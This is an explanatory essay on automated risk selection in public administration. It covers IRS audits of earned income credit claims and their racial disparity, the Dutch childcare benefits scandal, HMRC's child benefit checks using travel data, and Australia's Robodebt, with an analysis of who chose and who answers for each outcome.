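A program that ranks tax returns needs a target, which is the thing it should predict. According to public documents, the Dependent Database's target is people who claim refundable credits they are not eligible for. An invented example shows why the choice of target matters. Suppose an agency can afford two audits and has four returns, each claiming a $3,000 credit. If the credit is wrong, the taxpayer owes the amount in the third column, which includes the credit. If the credit is right, the whole return is correct.

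| Taxpayer | Chance of an overclaimed credit | Tax under-reported if so | Expected under-reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andre, who claims his unmarried partner's son | 80% | $3,000 | $2,400 |
| Bea, whose grandson lives with her part of the week | 70% | $3,000 | $2,100 |
| Carl, a roofer who may have left out cash income | 45% | $20,000 | $9,000 |
| Dina, a cleaner who may have inflated her expenses | 35% | $16,000 | $5,600 |

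The agency audits Andre and Bea if it ranks the returns by the chance of an overclaimed credit, and Carl and Dina if it ranks them by expected under-reporting, even though its beliefs about the four taxpayers are the same in both cases.

If the agency ranked taxpayers by expected dollars of overclaimed credit instead of by the chance of an overclaim, Andre and Bea would still come first, because their expected overclaims are larger than Carl's $1,350 and Dina's $1,050. The order changes only when the agency also counts the tax on business income. Similarly, Elzayn and colleagues found no evidence that the choice between predicting the likelihood of an overclaimed credit and predicting its size was a substantial cause of the racial gap. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) examines how this choice shifts audits between income groups.

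The table doesn't give a race for any of the four, but in the real population different groups tend to make different errors. Thorough audits of randomly chosen claimants found a wrongly claimed dependant on about 27% of Black taxpayers' returns and 16% of other taxpayers' returns. The researchers suggest one cause is a lower marriage rate among Black Americans, combined with a rule that stops people claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help to support the child. The claimants who hide the most business income are disproportionately non-Black.

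The researchers also used the random audits to simulate other targets, since ordinary audits only show what was wrong with returns the IRS had already picked. They kept the share of claimants audited at 1.45% and changed only the ranking.

| Returns selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's real selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
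| Largest actual credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted under-reporting of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual under-reporting of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The rows for actual errors assume perfect foresight, which no agency has. The IRS keeps the details of its program confidential, so the simulations are indirect evidence of how it works, but the one that predicts credit overclaims produces audit rates close to the real ones. In the simulations, targeting all under-reporting instead reverses the disparity.

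Targeting all under-reporting would also find more unpaid tax, even after subtracting the extra cost of the audits. An audit costs the IRS about $370 if the claimant has substantial business income and $23 otherwise, so the IRS would probably have to audit fewer people with the same staff.

### Whether anyone chose the disparity

Elzayn and colleagues call the choice of target a policy decision. Data can help an agency predict errors, but someone still has to decide which errors to pursue. The people who made this decision had reasons for it. The credit's high audit rate dates from a 1997 deal in which the Clinton administration and House Republicans preserved its funding in exchange for tougher enforcement. Official estimates put improper payments at around 25%, and postal audits are cheap. But Congress does not require the IRS to put overclaimed credits ahead of other errors, so the agency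 cannot blame the software for that priority.

However, one can argue that choosing a target does not mean choosing all its consequences. No one designed the program to look for Black taxpayers, whereas the Dutch tax authority used nationality as a risk factor in its childcare benefits scandal. An official who approved the search for ineligible claims decided that the IRS would audit low-income families. If he had no idea that it would audit Black families more than others, it is odd to say he chose that too. No audited taxpayer could have told him, because a racial pattern is not visible in one person's audit letter.

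This is a good argument that nobody intended the disparity, but a weaker defence against blame, because the knowledge condition also covers what people should have known. One warning was a 2019 article, cited by Elzayn and colleagues, which noted that the ten most heavily audited counties were predominantly Black and the ten least audited were not. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), describes the office's 2021 finding that the IRS audited disproportionately many claims in five southern states. An official could have dismissed that finding, since the IRS's filters had also found more signs of error in the heavily audited states.

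The lack of racial data only partly excuses the IRS. Not recording race makes it harder for an examiner to single people out, but it also hid the disparity in audits. Researchers instead estimated race from names and addresses, and the IRS has since used such estimates to study past audits, though not to select new ones.

The policy decision explains only part of the gap. Even with perfect detection of overclaimed credits, the gap among claimants would have been 1.08 percentage points, but it was actually 1.96. The researchers suspect that prediction errors account for some of the rest. For example, the birth records of children claimed by Black taxpayers are more likely to lack information about the father, which makes a valid claim harder to confirm.

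GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, also found that the IRS had not updated some of the risk scores since 2001 and that it judged its audits partly by how often they changed the tax due. The IRS counted a claimant's failure to reply as a change, and agency research had found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. Because the IRS used past results to plan new audits, it risked selecting people who don't answer letters instead of people who had made false claims. The agency was responsible for maintaining and checking the system, so someone can be at fault even if nobody chose this outcome.

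The moral position changed once the agency had confirmed the pattern. Until then, officials could say they had not known about it, although critics could reply that they should have. Anyone who kept the target after that did so expecting it to bring more audits to Black claimants. Expecting that result is different from wanting it, and a foreseen side effect can sometimes be justified. An official might argue, for instance, that the credit would lose political support without strict enforcement. But the official would now have to make that argument openly and explain why a less harmful target would not work, which is difficult when the simulated alternative also finds more unpaid tax. The agency could fairly ask for a limited time to test a replacement.

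### What the IRS changed

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, wrote to Senator Ron Wyden, chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, that the agency was "deeply concerned" by the findings. He said the IRS was evaluating changes to case selection, including focusing on broader tax issues instead of overclaims of the earned income credit. In September the IRS (2023) told Wyden it would substantially reduce postal audits of refundable credits in the coming fiscal year. It had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and was piloting two new ways of selecting claims.

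Auditing fewer claimants freezes fewer refunds but does not correct how the IRS selects them. If the IRS halved its audits of claimants and chose them in the same way, the audit rate would fall from 3.00% to 1.50% for Black claimants and from 1.04% to 0.52% for other claimants, so Black claimants would still be nearly three times as likely to be audited.

Only one of the pilots clearly tests a different target. As TIGTA describes them, the first uses machine learning to find ineligible credit claims more accurately, so it would still target Andre and Bea. The second looks for errors in the business expenses of people who claim refundable credits. It follows up the study's finding about larger amounts of under-reported tax. In May 2025 TIGTA reported that the IRS had significantly cut its audits of the credit but had no results yet on the racial disparity and no measurable goal for reducing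 it.

IRS managers replied that they would compare future results with the disparities already published, and that they aimed to select taxpayers solely by risk of noncompliance. But Andre and Carl are both at risk of noncompliance, so the agency still has to decide the main question of which kind matters more. It agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year.

### More models and fewer auditors

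The IRS has since expanded its use of AI while losing many of the people who would check it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 uses of AI at the agency in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022, and 65 of the 126 were exempt from public reporting. The research group that estimates taxpayers' race for the disparity studies had lost 63 employees who worked on AI. FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency's 'AI efforts will not succeed,' GAO says* reports that an official in that group said the IRS might shelve a model for flagging returns because it might lack the staff to do the audits.

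Staff cuts could also make it harder to change what audits target. Sahadi (2026), in *What are your chances of being audited now that the IRS is*, reported that just over a quarter of tax examiners and revenue agents had left or lost their jobs. Werfel, a former commissioner, told her that AI could help the IRS pick the right returns if people checked its output. But she also reported that AI could increase audits by mail, which produced almost all of the racial gap in 2014. Audits of business income take more time and expertise, so an agency short of experienced auditors has a practical reason to keep pursuing doubtful claims for children.

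In September 2026 the inspector general reported on five AI systems that help the IRS choose cases and that count as high-impact under federal rules. Two had no documented impact assessment and four had no records of data-quality tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation*. Staff said they had checked the data and found it fit for use, but without test records an outside inspector has little way to confirm what they checked. The agency has had reason to look for a racial pattern since 2023. It promised to complete the impact assessments by November 2026.

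## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The IRS's selection programs had no information about race, but the Dutch tax authority's risk model recorded whether a parent was a Dutch citizen and gave non-citizens a higher risk score. Between 2005 and 2019 the authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. It often demanded back everything it had paid them, in many cases tens of thousands of euros, and some families lost their homes. The authority did not start using the model until April 2013, and even then officials made every decision to stop or reclaim a benefit, though the affair has become a standard example of a harmful government algorithm.

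### How the model chose files

Childcare benefit covers up to 96% of the cost for the poorest parents and about a third for the richest. The state pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement later, so a mistake early in the year can leave a parent with a large debt. Software calculates the awards and releases the payments once a month. From 2013 to 2019 the model scored new applications and changes to existing ones, and officials then checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. The tax authority's benefits office ran a separate version for housing benefit.

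In a letter to parliament, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior finance minister responsible for benefits, explained how the model worked. Staff drew up a list of indicators, such as income, number of children, lack of a partner, benefit debts and the distance between home and nursery. They gave the model thousands of applications that officials had already judged correct or incorrect. The model kept the indicators that helped tell the two groups apart, found a cut-off for each (ten kilometres, say), and gave more weight to the better predictors. Each application received a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and over 90% of applications scored below 0.2. How far down the ranking officials went each month depended on how many staff were available.

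Staff retrained the model with new examples, including files the model had selected and some chosen at random. The random files added some information about people the model had not already flagged. But they could not correct officials' mistakes, because a file counted as "incorrect" whenever an official had decided it was. The minister admitted that officials had wrongly cut benefits when parents did not send in documents or when the office failed to record them properly. If staff used those files for retraining, the model would have learned to select parents who struggle with paperwork, whether or not they were entitled to the money.

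The model was opaque mainly to the parents and to the officials who handled their files. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) described it as a black box that could change how it worked without a programmer's instructions, which would make it resemble the learning machines that worried Matthias. But the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) obtained eight of the model's scorecards, dating from March 2016 to April 2019, for its July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. Each scorecard listed the indicators and their points, and managers could have read the same lists.

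### The citizenship indicator

Staff included citizenship because a gang had recently brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses and claim benefits, and because they had found that applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes on the forms. The indicator only showed whether an applicant had Dutch citizenship, regardless of any other nationality.

The deputy national ombudsman questioned the indicator in 2013, the year the model started. After hearing the office's explanation, he concluded that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could have a discriminatory effect. The office kept the indicator in the childcare model until October 2018, then dropped it because it no longer helped to predict errors.

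Nationality is partly relevant to the benefit, because foreigners qualify only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully. But the data protection authority found that the model had no indicator for lawful residence. It ruled that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, since a less intrusive method would have served the purpose. In April 2022 a new state secretary for finance told parliament about another indicator linked to nationality, which measured how long a person had held a Dutch citizen number (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2022). According to the model's documentation, this indicator was meant to determine how long someone had been in the country.

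Amnesty went further than the regulator and called the citizenship indicator racial profiling, arguing that nationality is one element of ethnicity. The scorecards are direct evidence of discrimination by nationality but weaker evidence of discrimination by ethnicity, because many of the parents from ethnic minorities were Dutch citizens and gained no points from this indicator.

### One mother's file

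An invented case shows what could happen after selection. Marta is a single Polish mother of two who earns €18,000 a year as a hospital cleaner in Rotterdam. In December 2015 she takes on extra shifts and asks for more hours of childcare. Her childcare has cost €20,000 so far that year. The benefit has covered 90%, or €18,000, leaving her €2,000 to pay. She has paid only €1,700 because she fell behind in the summer.

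The model gives Marta a high score. Her existing payments continue, but the office holds back the increase while an official looks at her file. (Amnesty wrote that selection immediately suspended a parent's payments, but according to the 2021 letter, only new applicants went without any payment, sometimes for several months.) The official knows neither Marta's score nor why the model picked her. He asks for her contract, her invoices and proof of payment, and finds that she is €300 short.

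If the authority had counted the costs that she and the benefit had actually covered, the total would have been €19,700. Her benefit would have been 90 per cent of that, or €17,730, so she would have owed €270. But until late 2019 the authority read the law to mean that a parent who had not paid her full share could lose the whole benefit. The official could therefore stop the payments and demand back the full €18,000.

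According to Amnesty, officials automatically attributed a parent's debt to "deliberate intent or gross negligence" if it exceeded €3,000 and they had already labelled the parent a fraudster. Parents with that label could not repay in instalments. About 12% of the childcare benefit applications that the model selected resulted in that label.

Parents who lost the benefit had often not sent in all their documents. For *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the benefits office reviewed a sample of its old files, including 100 childcare cases in which officials had stopped the benefit after the model selected the file. Officials had sent letters asking for documents in 92 of these cases. The reply was complete in two cases and missing or incomplete in 88. The law required a reminder and a further deadline before the office could stop the benefit,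 but officials had sent a reminder in only six of the 88. They also marked 91 of the 100 parents for a manual check of any new application or reported change.

Marta could object, but few people did. Of the nearly 93,000 childcare and housing applications the model selected, about 3,700 led to a formal objection. In the childcare sample, officials accepted 46 of the 67 objections and requests for review, so many of the people who did not object may also have had a good case.

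### How much of the harm came from the model

The 2024 study compared 600 childcare files that the model had picked with 600 that the office had picked by a much simpler rule, which treated a large benefit as a high risk. Officials treated the two groups much alike, though they were more likely to send a reminder in the model's group (71 of 221 cases, against 14 of 197). The state later recognised 146 of 500 parents in the model's group as victims and 145 of 500 in the other, not counting the recognised victims whom the researchers had deliberately included. Marta would probably have received the same demand if an official had opened her file because of the size of her benefit.

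The comparison has limits. The office's own staff examined the files, although two outside professors checked the design and results. The simple rule drew on data that staff had prepared for the model. The office also regarded both groups as high risk, so the similarity may only mean that it treated both badly.

The study also could not show whether the model selected people fairly. An analysis that the government published with the April 2022 letter found that the selected group included a disproportionate number of single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality. A parent selected partly because she was not Dutch went through a check that an otherwise identical Dutch parent might have avoided, even if officials then treated everyone equally. Most of those selected scored high on so many indicators that changing one, such as citizenship, would probably not have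 taken them off the list. Citizenship could still contribute to their selection, just as each manager's vote contributes to a 3–0 decision even though changing one vote would not change the result.

Many families suffered without the model selecting them. The accusations began eight years before the model existed. In one early case, investigators raided a childminding agency that had been claiming benefits without collecting the parents' share of the cost. The agency's director went to prison, but the tax authority still made the parents repay the money the agency had received in their names.

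In 2014 the authority classified 317 clients of a childminding agency in Eindhoven as fraudsters, almost all of whom had dual citizenship. Suspicions about the agency dated from 2011, and visits to sixteen of its childminders had produced no evidence of fraud. Officials also searched for particular nationalities by hand. Amnesty reports that an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

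There is no exact count of the harmed families whom the model never selected, but the available figures give a rough minimum share. By June 2021, the state had paid at least €30,000 each to 19,000 parents. By early 2024, it had recognised as victims about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people whom the model had selected for checks on either benefit. Even if the 19,000 parents were the only victims, the model never selected about 70% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the number of victims grew after 2021.

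Some of those families may still have had a risk score in their file. In December 2021 the government told parliament that the office had not used the model in its investigations of organised fraud. Four months later the government admitted that a screening team had added the scores to its assessments and could pass them on to investigators. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers later examined the sharing of scores with partner organisations and found that this sharing had not directly led officials to stop or correct benefits.

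### Whether discretion moved to the designers

The Dutch public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002) that computers shift important choices from the officials who handle cases to the people who turn the law into code. Officials who once judged each person themselves start filling in screens instead, and eventually the software decides the routine cases. Bovens and Zouridis worried that courts and parliaments would have little control over the choices made in writing the code.

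Their thesis describes the first half of Marta's case well. Software calculated and paid nearly all the benefits, and a small group of staff and data specialists chose most of the indicators in 2013. The decision to count citizenship affected every application for years, and the official who opened the file could not see it. However, the designers shared some of this power with their colleagues. They chose which data the model could use, but the weights came from past decisions by officials.

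The thesis fits the second half less well. Officials still decided whether to telephone, whether to send a reminder and whether to mark a parent for future checks. The office's instructions on marking parents were inconclusive, so officials had to use their own judgement. They reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of the selected cases and left it unchanged or raised it in the rest, so they did not show the simple deference to the model that automation bias might lead one to expect.

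The law and court rulings, rather than software, led officials to believe they had no discretion to be lenient. The benefits law of 2005 had no hardship clause, and the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, repeatedly upheld demands for full repayment. In 2010, parliament asked that the tax authority pursue fraudulent agencies instead of parents who had acted in good faith, but the social affairs minister replied that the law did not allow it. In October 2019, the Council of State reversed its position and held that the authority could consider whether a demand was proportionate.

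An official who had demanded the whole €18,000 in 2015 could reasonably say that the country's highest administrative court had ruled he had no choice. Ministers and members of parliament could not use that excuse so easily, because they could have changed the law. Legislators and judges, who are easy to overlook in a theory about software designers, therefore held much of the power that mattered in this case.

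### Who had to answer

Managers had several warnings. An employee who handled objections between 2014 and 2016 repeatedly told his supervisor that the office was treating parents unfairly and without a sound legal basis. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, an in-house lawyer, advised the authority to stop fighting parents in court. Neither his reports nor her advice changed the policy. The National Ombudsman also criticised the authority that year for its disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families in the Eindhoven case. In July 2017 the tax authority told the data protection authority that it did not use nationality to select parents for extra checks. The director of the benefits office did not correct this until April 2019.

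A parliamentary committee questioned officials and ministers in November 2020. Former heads of the tax authority blamed the social affairs ministry, and a day later officials from that ministry blamed the tax authority. In its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, the committee criticised both, along with the cabinet, the Council of State and parliament. This was a problem of many hands, but not the kind of responsibility gap Matthias described, because several of those involved had been told what was happening and could have acted.

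The committee had not asked civil servants about racial profiling, because their answers might have compromised a later prosecution. On 7 January 2021 prosecutors announced that they would not open a criminal investigation. They cited the state's immunity and said that the parents' treatment had resulted from administrative and political choices, for which people should be held accountable politically. The civil servants had therefore not answered questions about profiling before the committee or in a criminal investigation. A few days later, a group of parents filed a criminal complaint against five current and former ministers.

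The cabinet resigned on 15 January. Dutch ministers answer to parliament for what their officials do, even if they knew nothing about it, and losing office is the most serious political consequence they can face. This was accountability by Bovens's definition, because there had been a forum, questions, a judgement and a consequence. But the whole cabinet resigned together, regardless of what each member had done, two months before an election that was already due. It stayed on as a caretaker government, and Mark Rutte remained prime minister until 2024.

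Menno Snel, the junior finance minister, resigned over the affair in December 2019, although six months earlier he had wanted to compensate the Eindhoven parents. The cabinet had refused, partly for fear of setting a precedent. A minister's resignation shows that the government accepts responsibility for a failure, but it does not establish who chose the citizenship indicator or who ignored Palmen's advice.

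The data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million in December 2021 for the unlawful use of nationality data. In April 2022 it issued a second fine, of €3.7 million, over a separate list of people the tax authority suspected of fraud. Both times one part of the state was fining another, so the people who had built and run the systems paid nothing.

In 2024 a broader parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), re-examined the model. According to the benefits office's study, the inquiry found that the technical provision was inadequate, the model lacked statistically relevant risk indicators, and nobody had corrected it for bias. Staff had built the model to find applications with errors, but the inquiry also found that in practice the office confused the risk of an error with the risk of fraud. As a result, someone like Marta, who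 had made a mistake, could be given the same label as someone who had committed fraud.

Compensation has been slow. In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. By June 2021, 42,000 people had come forward, but the authorities cooperated poorly and the procedures were so complicated that some parents faced years of waiting. Four years after the promise, the government still had not decided whether to compensate people specifically for being selected by the model.

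The benefits office has permanently stopped using the old model, but in December 2024 it was testing a new one for housing benefit. It argued that it receives far too many applications to check them all by hand. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling. A halt would prevent another hidden citizenship score, but the office would still have to decide which applications to check.

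## Automated benefit checks in Britain and Australia, and the search for who decided

In August 2025 HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, which also pays child benefit, began checking claimants against records of international travel. If a parent seemed to have left the country and not come back, HMRC stopped the payments at once and wrote to ask for proof of residence. It treated these families much as the invented benefits agency treated the couple with two daughters. No single official was in charge of the scheme. By the end of October HMRC had stopped payments to 23,794 families, about 60% of whom turned out to be entitled to the money.

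In Australia, an earlier scheme called Robodebt raised false debts against hundreds of thousands of people. Investigators have named two officials who misled others about it.

### A record of who meant to fly

A parent who claims child benefit for a newborn may not hear from HMRC again until the child is 16. Parents who emigrate without telling HMRC can therefore collect the benefit for years. In 2021, HMRC saw that travel data held by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, might reveal these parents, according to *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog.

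Most of this data comes from passenger details that airlines send before a flight. Britain does not collect border-control data on people leaving, so the Home Office knows who intended to fly, but not always who did. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* mentions a woman who never boarded because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate. At first, the scheme also used only flight data, so anyone who flew out and came home by ferry still appeared to be abroad.

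The Home Office had warned HMRC that the data could not prove where anyone lived and was only a starting point for enquiries. HMRC accepted this and included other checks in a pilot from March to December 2024. The Home Office searched its records for 200,000 randomly chosen claimants and found 4,262 who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC removed 79 of them for reasons such as the claimant having died. Experienced staff then looked up the rest in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and deduct tax. Another 527 people, 12% of the original matches, still seemed to have a job in Britain. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and wrote to them.

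HMRC found 61% of those 3,656 ineligible, compared with about 50% in its other child benefit enquiries, and took this as confirmation that it was right to suspend payments first. But the pilot had also cut off 1,411 eligible families. The 61% figure is also less reliable than it looks, because HMRC ended the payments of anyone who did not reply. Some of those people had presumably emigrated, but HMRC had learned only that they had not replied.

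### What changed between the pilot and the rollout

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Period searched for absences | 12 months | Five years |
| Employment check | Before HMRC opened an enquiry | At the end of the enquiry |
| Staff | Experienced compliance staff | Temporary staff |
| First form | 14 questions | 73 questions for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area |
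| Payments | Suspended at once | Suspended at once |
| Enquiries | 3,656 | 23,794 |

At a workshop in May 2025 attended by operations staff, analysts and policy staff, HMRC decided to move the employment check to the end of the process. It had planned to use people from its tax credits teams, who were used to compliance work, but they were not available in time, so it took on temporary staff. Reading PAYE records requires some judgement because, for example, a company director can be on a British payroll while living in Spain. HMRC thought this too complicated for inexperienced staff to do at the start. After the move, the check could still prevent HMRC from wrongly ending a family's benefit, but it came too late to prevent HMRC from wrongly suspending the payments.

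HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making, because its staff made each decision to suspend or end a payment. This describes the procedure correctly, but HMRC relied on temporary staff whom it considered too inexperienced to check whether a claimant had a job, so their involvement gave families little protection.

The workshop also approved the longer form. Some parents who live in Europe can still claim under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, and the pilot had shown that HMRC needed more information to identify them. HMRC sent the form to everyone whose trip had been to the European Economic Area, whatever their nationality, without testing it first. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* describes the case of one recipient, Simon Pilbrow. He had taken his family to Vienna for five days in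 2023, flying in and out of Heathrow. Two years later HMRC said it had no record of his return and asked for three months of bank statements, a letter from his child's school and hospital records. Pilbrow, who works at Tesco, pointed out that his PAYE record would have shown that he lived in Britain.

Nobody planned the longer search period. The data-sharing agreement allowed it, and the Home Office matched about the same proportion of claimants as before, so HMRC noticed the change only after the rollout had begun. The longer period meant HMRC could stop a child's benefit because of a trip the parent had taken before the child was born.

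A cross-government board, co-chaired by the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, might have caught the other two changes. It had overseen the pilot, and the data sharing received final approval as a permanent arrangement in July 2025, two months after the workshop. HMRC did not tell the board about the planned changes because it regarded them as internal matters outside the board's remit. The board had therefore judged the scheme on the results of a pilot whose main safeguard HMRC had already decided to move. The board told the National Audit Office that it would expect to hear about major changes.

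### A scheme with no owner

Large British government projects normally have a *senior responsible owner*, a named official who answers for the whole project. HMRC's internal auditors reported in December 2025 that this scheme had none. Staff also needed no committee's approval to move from the pilot to the rollout. The National Audit Office was told that staff at the workshop had felt "empowered" to decide for themselves.

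The lack of an owner made it harder to find someone to question afterwards, and it probably also contributed to the bad decision. The people at the workshop solved a staffing problem by moving the check. They had not consulted HMRC's own specialists in dealing with claimants, and nobody there had to answer for the change's effect on families. An owner would have had to approve stopping more people's money to deal with a shortage of trained staff, and might at least have asked how many people that meant. HMRC knew from the pilot that the check removed about one match in eight.

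An owner might still have agreed. HMRC expected the scheme to save £14 for every £1 it spent, and it had already accepted that some eligible families would lose their payments for a while. An assessment before the rollout called the effect on them a "small additional administrational burden". But if an owner had signed off the change, there would be a dated decision with a name on it, which the tracing view of responsibility requires. The National Audit Office gives the month of the workshop and the kinds of staff who attended, but no names. It also doesn't say which senior manager allowed the rollout to start without an owner, although that manager may be more to blame than anyone at the workshop.

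The Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records that HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, apologised to the committee in January 2026 and said that the judgement behind moving the check had been wrong. He said the aim had been to streamline the work as it expanded. He did not mention the lack of experienced staff, which the National Audit Office reported five months later as the main reason for the decision. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, asked why nobody had foreseen the trouble in Northern Ireland. Many people there fly from Belfast but return through Dublin and cross the land border, which leaves no record of their arrival. Marks's colleague Jonathan Athow replied that the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, too few to show the pattern. But the gaps in travel data for Ireland were already documented, so HMRC did not need a pilot to find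 them. Of the 826 Northern Irish claimants in the rollout, 744 were eligible.

The knowledge condition is easier to apply to what HMRC did in October. It learned of the problem around the middle of the month, as calls from parents increased. In the two weeks from 13 October it opened 9,839 new enquiries, about 40% of the total and more than in any other fortnight. It stopped opening them at the end of the month. The National Audit Office notes that HMRC changed its procedures within two to four weeks, which is quick for a large public body. But because the scheme could suspend benefits for 5,000 families in a week, someone needed the authority to halt it within a day.

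### How many families were eligible

The reported number of eligible families rose over several months. HMRC first told the Treasury Committee that it had confirmed 3,673 by the end of October. *Child Benefit*, a written answer that December by Treasury minister Tomlinson (2025), gave 14,994 for the end of November, or 63% of the total. *HMRC warning* (Laleye, 2025) reported an MP's conclusion that HMRC had found only 4.3% were claiming incorrectly. In January, Marks raised the eligible count to 17,048.

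HMRC then found errors in its figures. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), which summarises Marks's March letter to the committee, explains that staff had included cases HMRC had assessed but never opened. Marks (2026) gave the latest figures in another letter in September.

| Date of count | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open | Source |
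|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of November 2025 | 14,994 | 1,019 | 7,781 | Tomlinson |
| End of December 2025 | 17,048 | 1,109 | about 5,600 | Treasury Committee |
| March 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | about 500 | Beyond the Vote |
| April 2026 | 14,156 | 9,010 | 628 | National Audit Office |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | about 100 | Marks |

The eligible figure fell because of the counting error. Marks's revised figure for the end of December is 12,800, over 4,000 lower than the one he gave in January. The ineligible figure rose because about 10,000 enquiries were still open at the end of the year, and HMRC closed most of them in January and February. Marks had told the committee that the people in the open cases had not responded and so were "deemed to have left the country". The MP's 4.3% was much too low because it treated unfinished cases as if HMRC would find all of those families eligible.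 HMRC's own estimate was too high. In an internal report from November 2025, obtained by The Detail, officials still expected to find 64% of the cases ineligible.

The National Audit Office (NAO) figures for April differ from HMRC's mainly in how they classify 507 people. HMRC had ruled them ineligible but reopened their cases when they asked it to reconsider, and the NAO counted them as open. Adding them to the 9,010 people the NAO counted as ineligible gives almost exactly the 9,500 that HMRC reported. The NAO put 38% of the families in the ineligible group and 59% in the eligible group, which consists of 8,829 people whose eligibility HMRC confirmed and 5,327 whom it cleared through belated employment checks. An NAO press release gives the number of eligible claimants as "over 8000", which appears to leave out the 5,327, although they had lost their payments too.

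These two numbers also give an estimate of how much difference the workshop made. If HMRC had checked employment first, it might have spared 5,327 of the eligible families, but it would still have opened about 18,500 enquiries and suspended payments to the other 8,829. The estimate is rough because, as Tomlinson (2026) told Parliament in *Child Benefit*, HMRC cannot completely separate the people its checks cleared from those who sent in evidence. HMRC had also begun to accept confirmation by telephone, which made it easier for people to be counted as eligible. Even so, most of the eligible families seem to have lost their payments because of a policy, dating from the pilot, of suspending first and asking afterwards. HMRC said this was how it ran similar small-scale checks. The internal report that The Detail obtained gives another reason, that suspension prompted people to get in touch.

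### Sixty-three pounds each

HMRC backdated the payments it restored, but until then a family with two children went without £43.30 a week. By April 2026 HMRC had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, an average of about £63 each. It cited the low number of complaints and the small amount of compensation as signs of how claimants had fared. Both are weak evidence, since parents had to show financial loss or distress to be compensated, and many were probably glad to stop corresponding with HMRC. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls about the rollout. It could not tell the National Audit Office how long families had waited on average for their money.

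HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with a different procedure. Parents now have at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends anything, and another month before it makes a final decision. Staff check employment records first, and the Home Office includes journeys by ferry and through the Channel Tunnel. HMRC has removed Northern Irish claimants who travelled to Ireland, as well as cases where the child was born after the trip. It asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four. It began with 50 new enquiries a week.

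By late July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new rules and closed about 650, almost half of which found the claimant ineligible. That proportion may well rise, because ineligible cases took longest to close in the first rollout. But the figures so far suggest that HMRC is still writing to many people who have done nothing wrong. The important improvement is that eligible parents who reply on time now keep the benefit, though they still spend an afternoon on paperwork.

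### How Robodebt turned a true income into a false debt

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Under Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had declared with the income employers had reported to the tax office, often as a single annual total. If the two differed and the person could not explain why, the system spread the employer's total evenly over the fortnights it covered.

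Suppose Priya earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the second half. Her income for the year is 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, including the months when she earned nothing.

Suppose her benefit follows an invented rule that pays A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. Priya truthfully declared no income in the second half of the year and received the full A$600 each fortnight. On an income of A$1,000 a fortnight, she would have been due only A$600 − 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$200) = A$200. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of A$400 a fortnight, or A$5,200 over 13 fortnights, even though she owes nothing.

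The tax office's annual total was correct, but the fortnightly average would have been correct only if Priya had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year. The total did not show whether her income was steady or had stopped in December. HMRC made a similar mistake when it treated a missing return flight as evidence of emigration. Both agencies then left claimants to disprove the inference, which for Priya would have meant finding payslips that might be several years old.

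The people who designed Robodebt had reason to know it was unlawful. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated like Priya's had no legal basis. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was crude, cruel and illegal.

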